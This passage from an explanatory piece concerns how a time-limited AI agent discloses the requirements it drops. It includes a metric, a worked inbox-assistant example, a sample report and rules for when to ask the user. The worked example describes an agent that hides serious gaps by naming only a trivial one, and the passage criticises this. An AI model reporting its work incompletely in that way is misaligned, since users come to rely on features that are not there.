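| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | The user can accept the gap or increase the budget | The selection was sound, but the user may rely on something that isn't there |
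| Avoidable | The user can send the work back | The agent chose badly and the user doesn't know |

Disclosure should name the requirement. "Covers the main functionality" doesn't tell the user anything about R4, and a list of trivial gaps can hide a serious one. An evaluator can measure this with

disclosed share = weight of the missing requirements that the report names ÷ weight of all missing requirements.

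Suppose an agent has 50 minutes to build the inbox assistant, and each requirement takes as many minutes as it had words. The agent builds R1, R2 and R3 and says only that it hasn't added bullet points (R6). The missing requirements, R4, R5 and R6, have a total weight of 16, and R6 has a weight of 1, so the disclosed share is 6 percent. All three gaps are avoidable, as they were in the 50-word version with the same units.

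### A sample omission report

If the agent had instead made the best selection, it could send the user this report with the finished assistant:

> The assistant suggests emails to delete, uses bullet points, and waits for your approval before deleting anything. It never suggests mail from the one bank address in your contacts, but it may suggest mail from any other addresses the bank uses. Suggestions appear by date instead of grouped by sender, and there is no weekly report, because those two requirements didn't fit in the 50 minutes. With 5 more minutes, grouping by sender could replace the bullet points, and with 30 more, the assistant could do everything you asked for.

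The third paragraph is easy to forget because the agent did build R5. But the rule covers less than the user asked for, and without this paragraph the user would find out only when a letter from the bank appeared among the suggestions. The last paragraph describes what it would take to close the gaps, so the user can disagree with the agent's choices without having to work out the alternatives.

A project with 500 requirements may have more gaps than a user can read about. The report should then list the gaps in order of importance, give the number of minor ones, and point to the full list. Non-negotiable requirements should come first, even if the agent met them, each with the test that shows whether it works.

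The evaluator checks that every requirement this report describes as working passes a test, and that the report lists every gap found in the product. To test the bank rule, for instance, the evaluator could put emails from several of the bank's addresses in the inbox and see which ones the assistant suggests.

### When an agent should ask before cutting

A report at the end comes too late for some decisions. Asking is worthwhile if

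chance that the user would choose differently × cost of a wrong choice > cost of asking.

If there is a 20 percent chance that the user would rather have the weekly report than what the agent plans to build, and changing it later would take 30 minutes, not asking wastes 6 minutes on average, so a question that takes the user one minute to answer is worth asking. A question about which of two bullet styles to use almost certainly isn't, and an agent that asks about every detail will teach the user to approve without reading.

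The estimate is hard to make when the agent doesn't know the user's priorities, so simpler rules are useful. An agent should ask before dropping or weakening a requirement if the user has called it non-negotiable, if other people would bear the harm, or if the result would be hard to undo. It should also ask if two selections are nearly equal in value but would produce very different products, as when a 20-minute budget allows either R1 alone or R4 and R6. If it starts arguing that a weaker version of a requirement is acceptable, it should let the user decide.

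The best time for an agent to ask questions is after it has studied the task and before it has built anything that depends on its choice. Wang and Zhang interrupt their agent at this point. The agent can put all its questions in one message and say which option it would choose for each.

If nobody answers, the agent should take the option that is easiest to reverse and say so in its report. For example, if it runs short of time to build the approval step in the inbox assistant, it can leave out the delete function. The assistant would still suggest emails to delete, but the user would have to delete them by hand.
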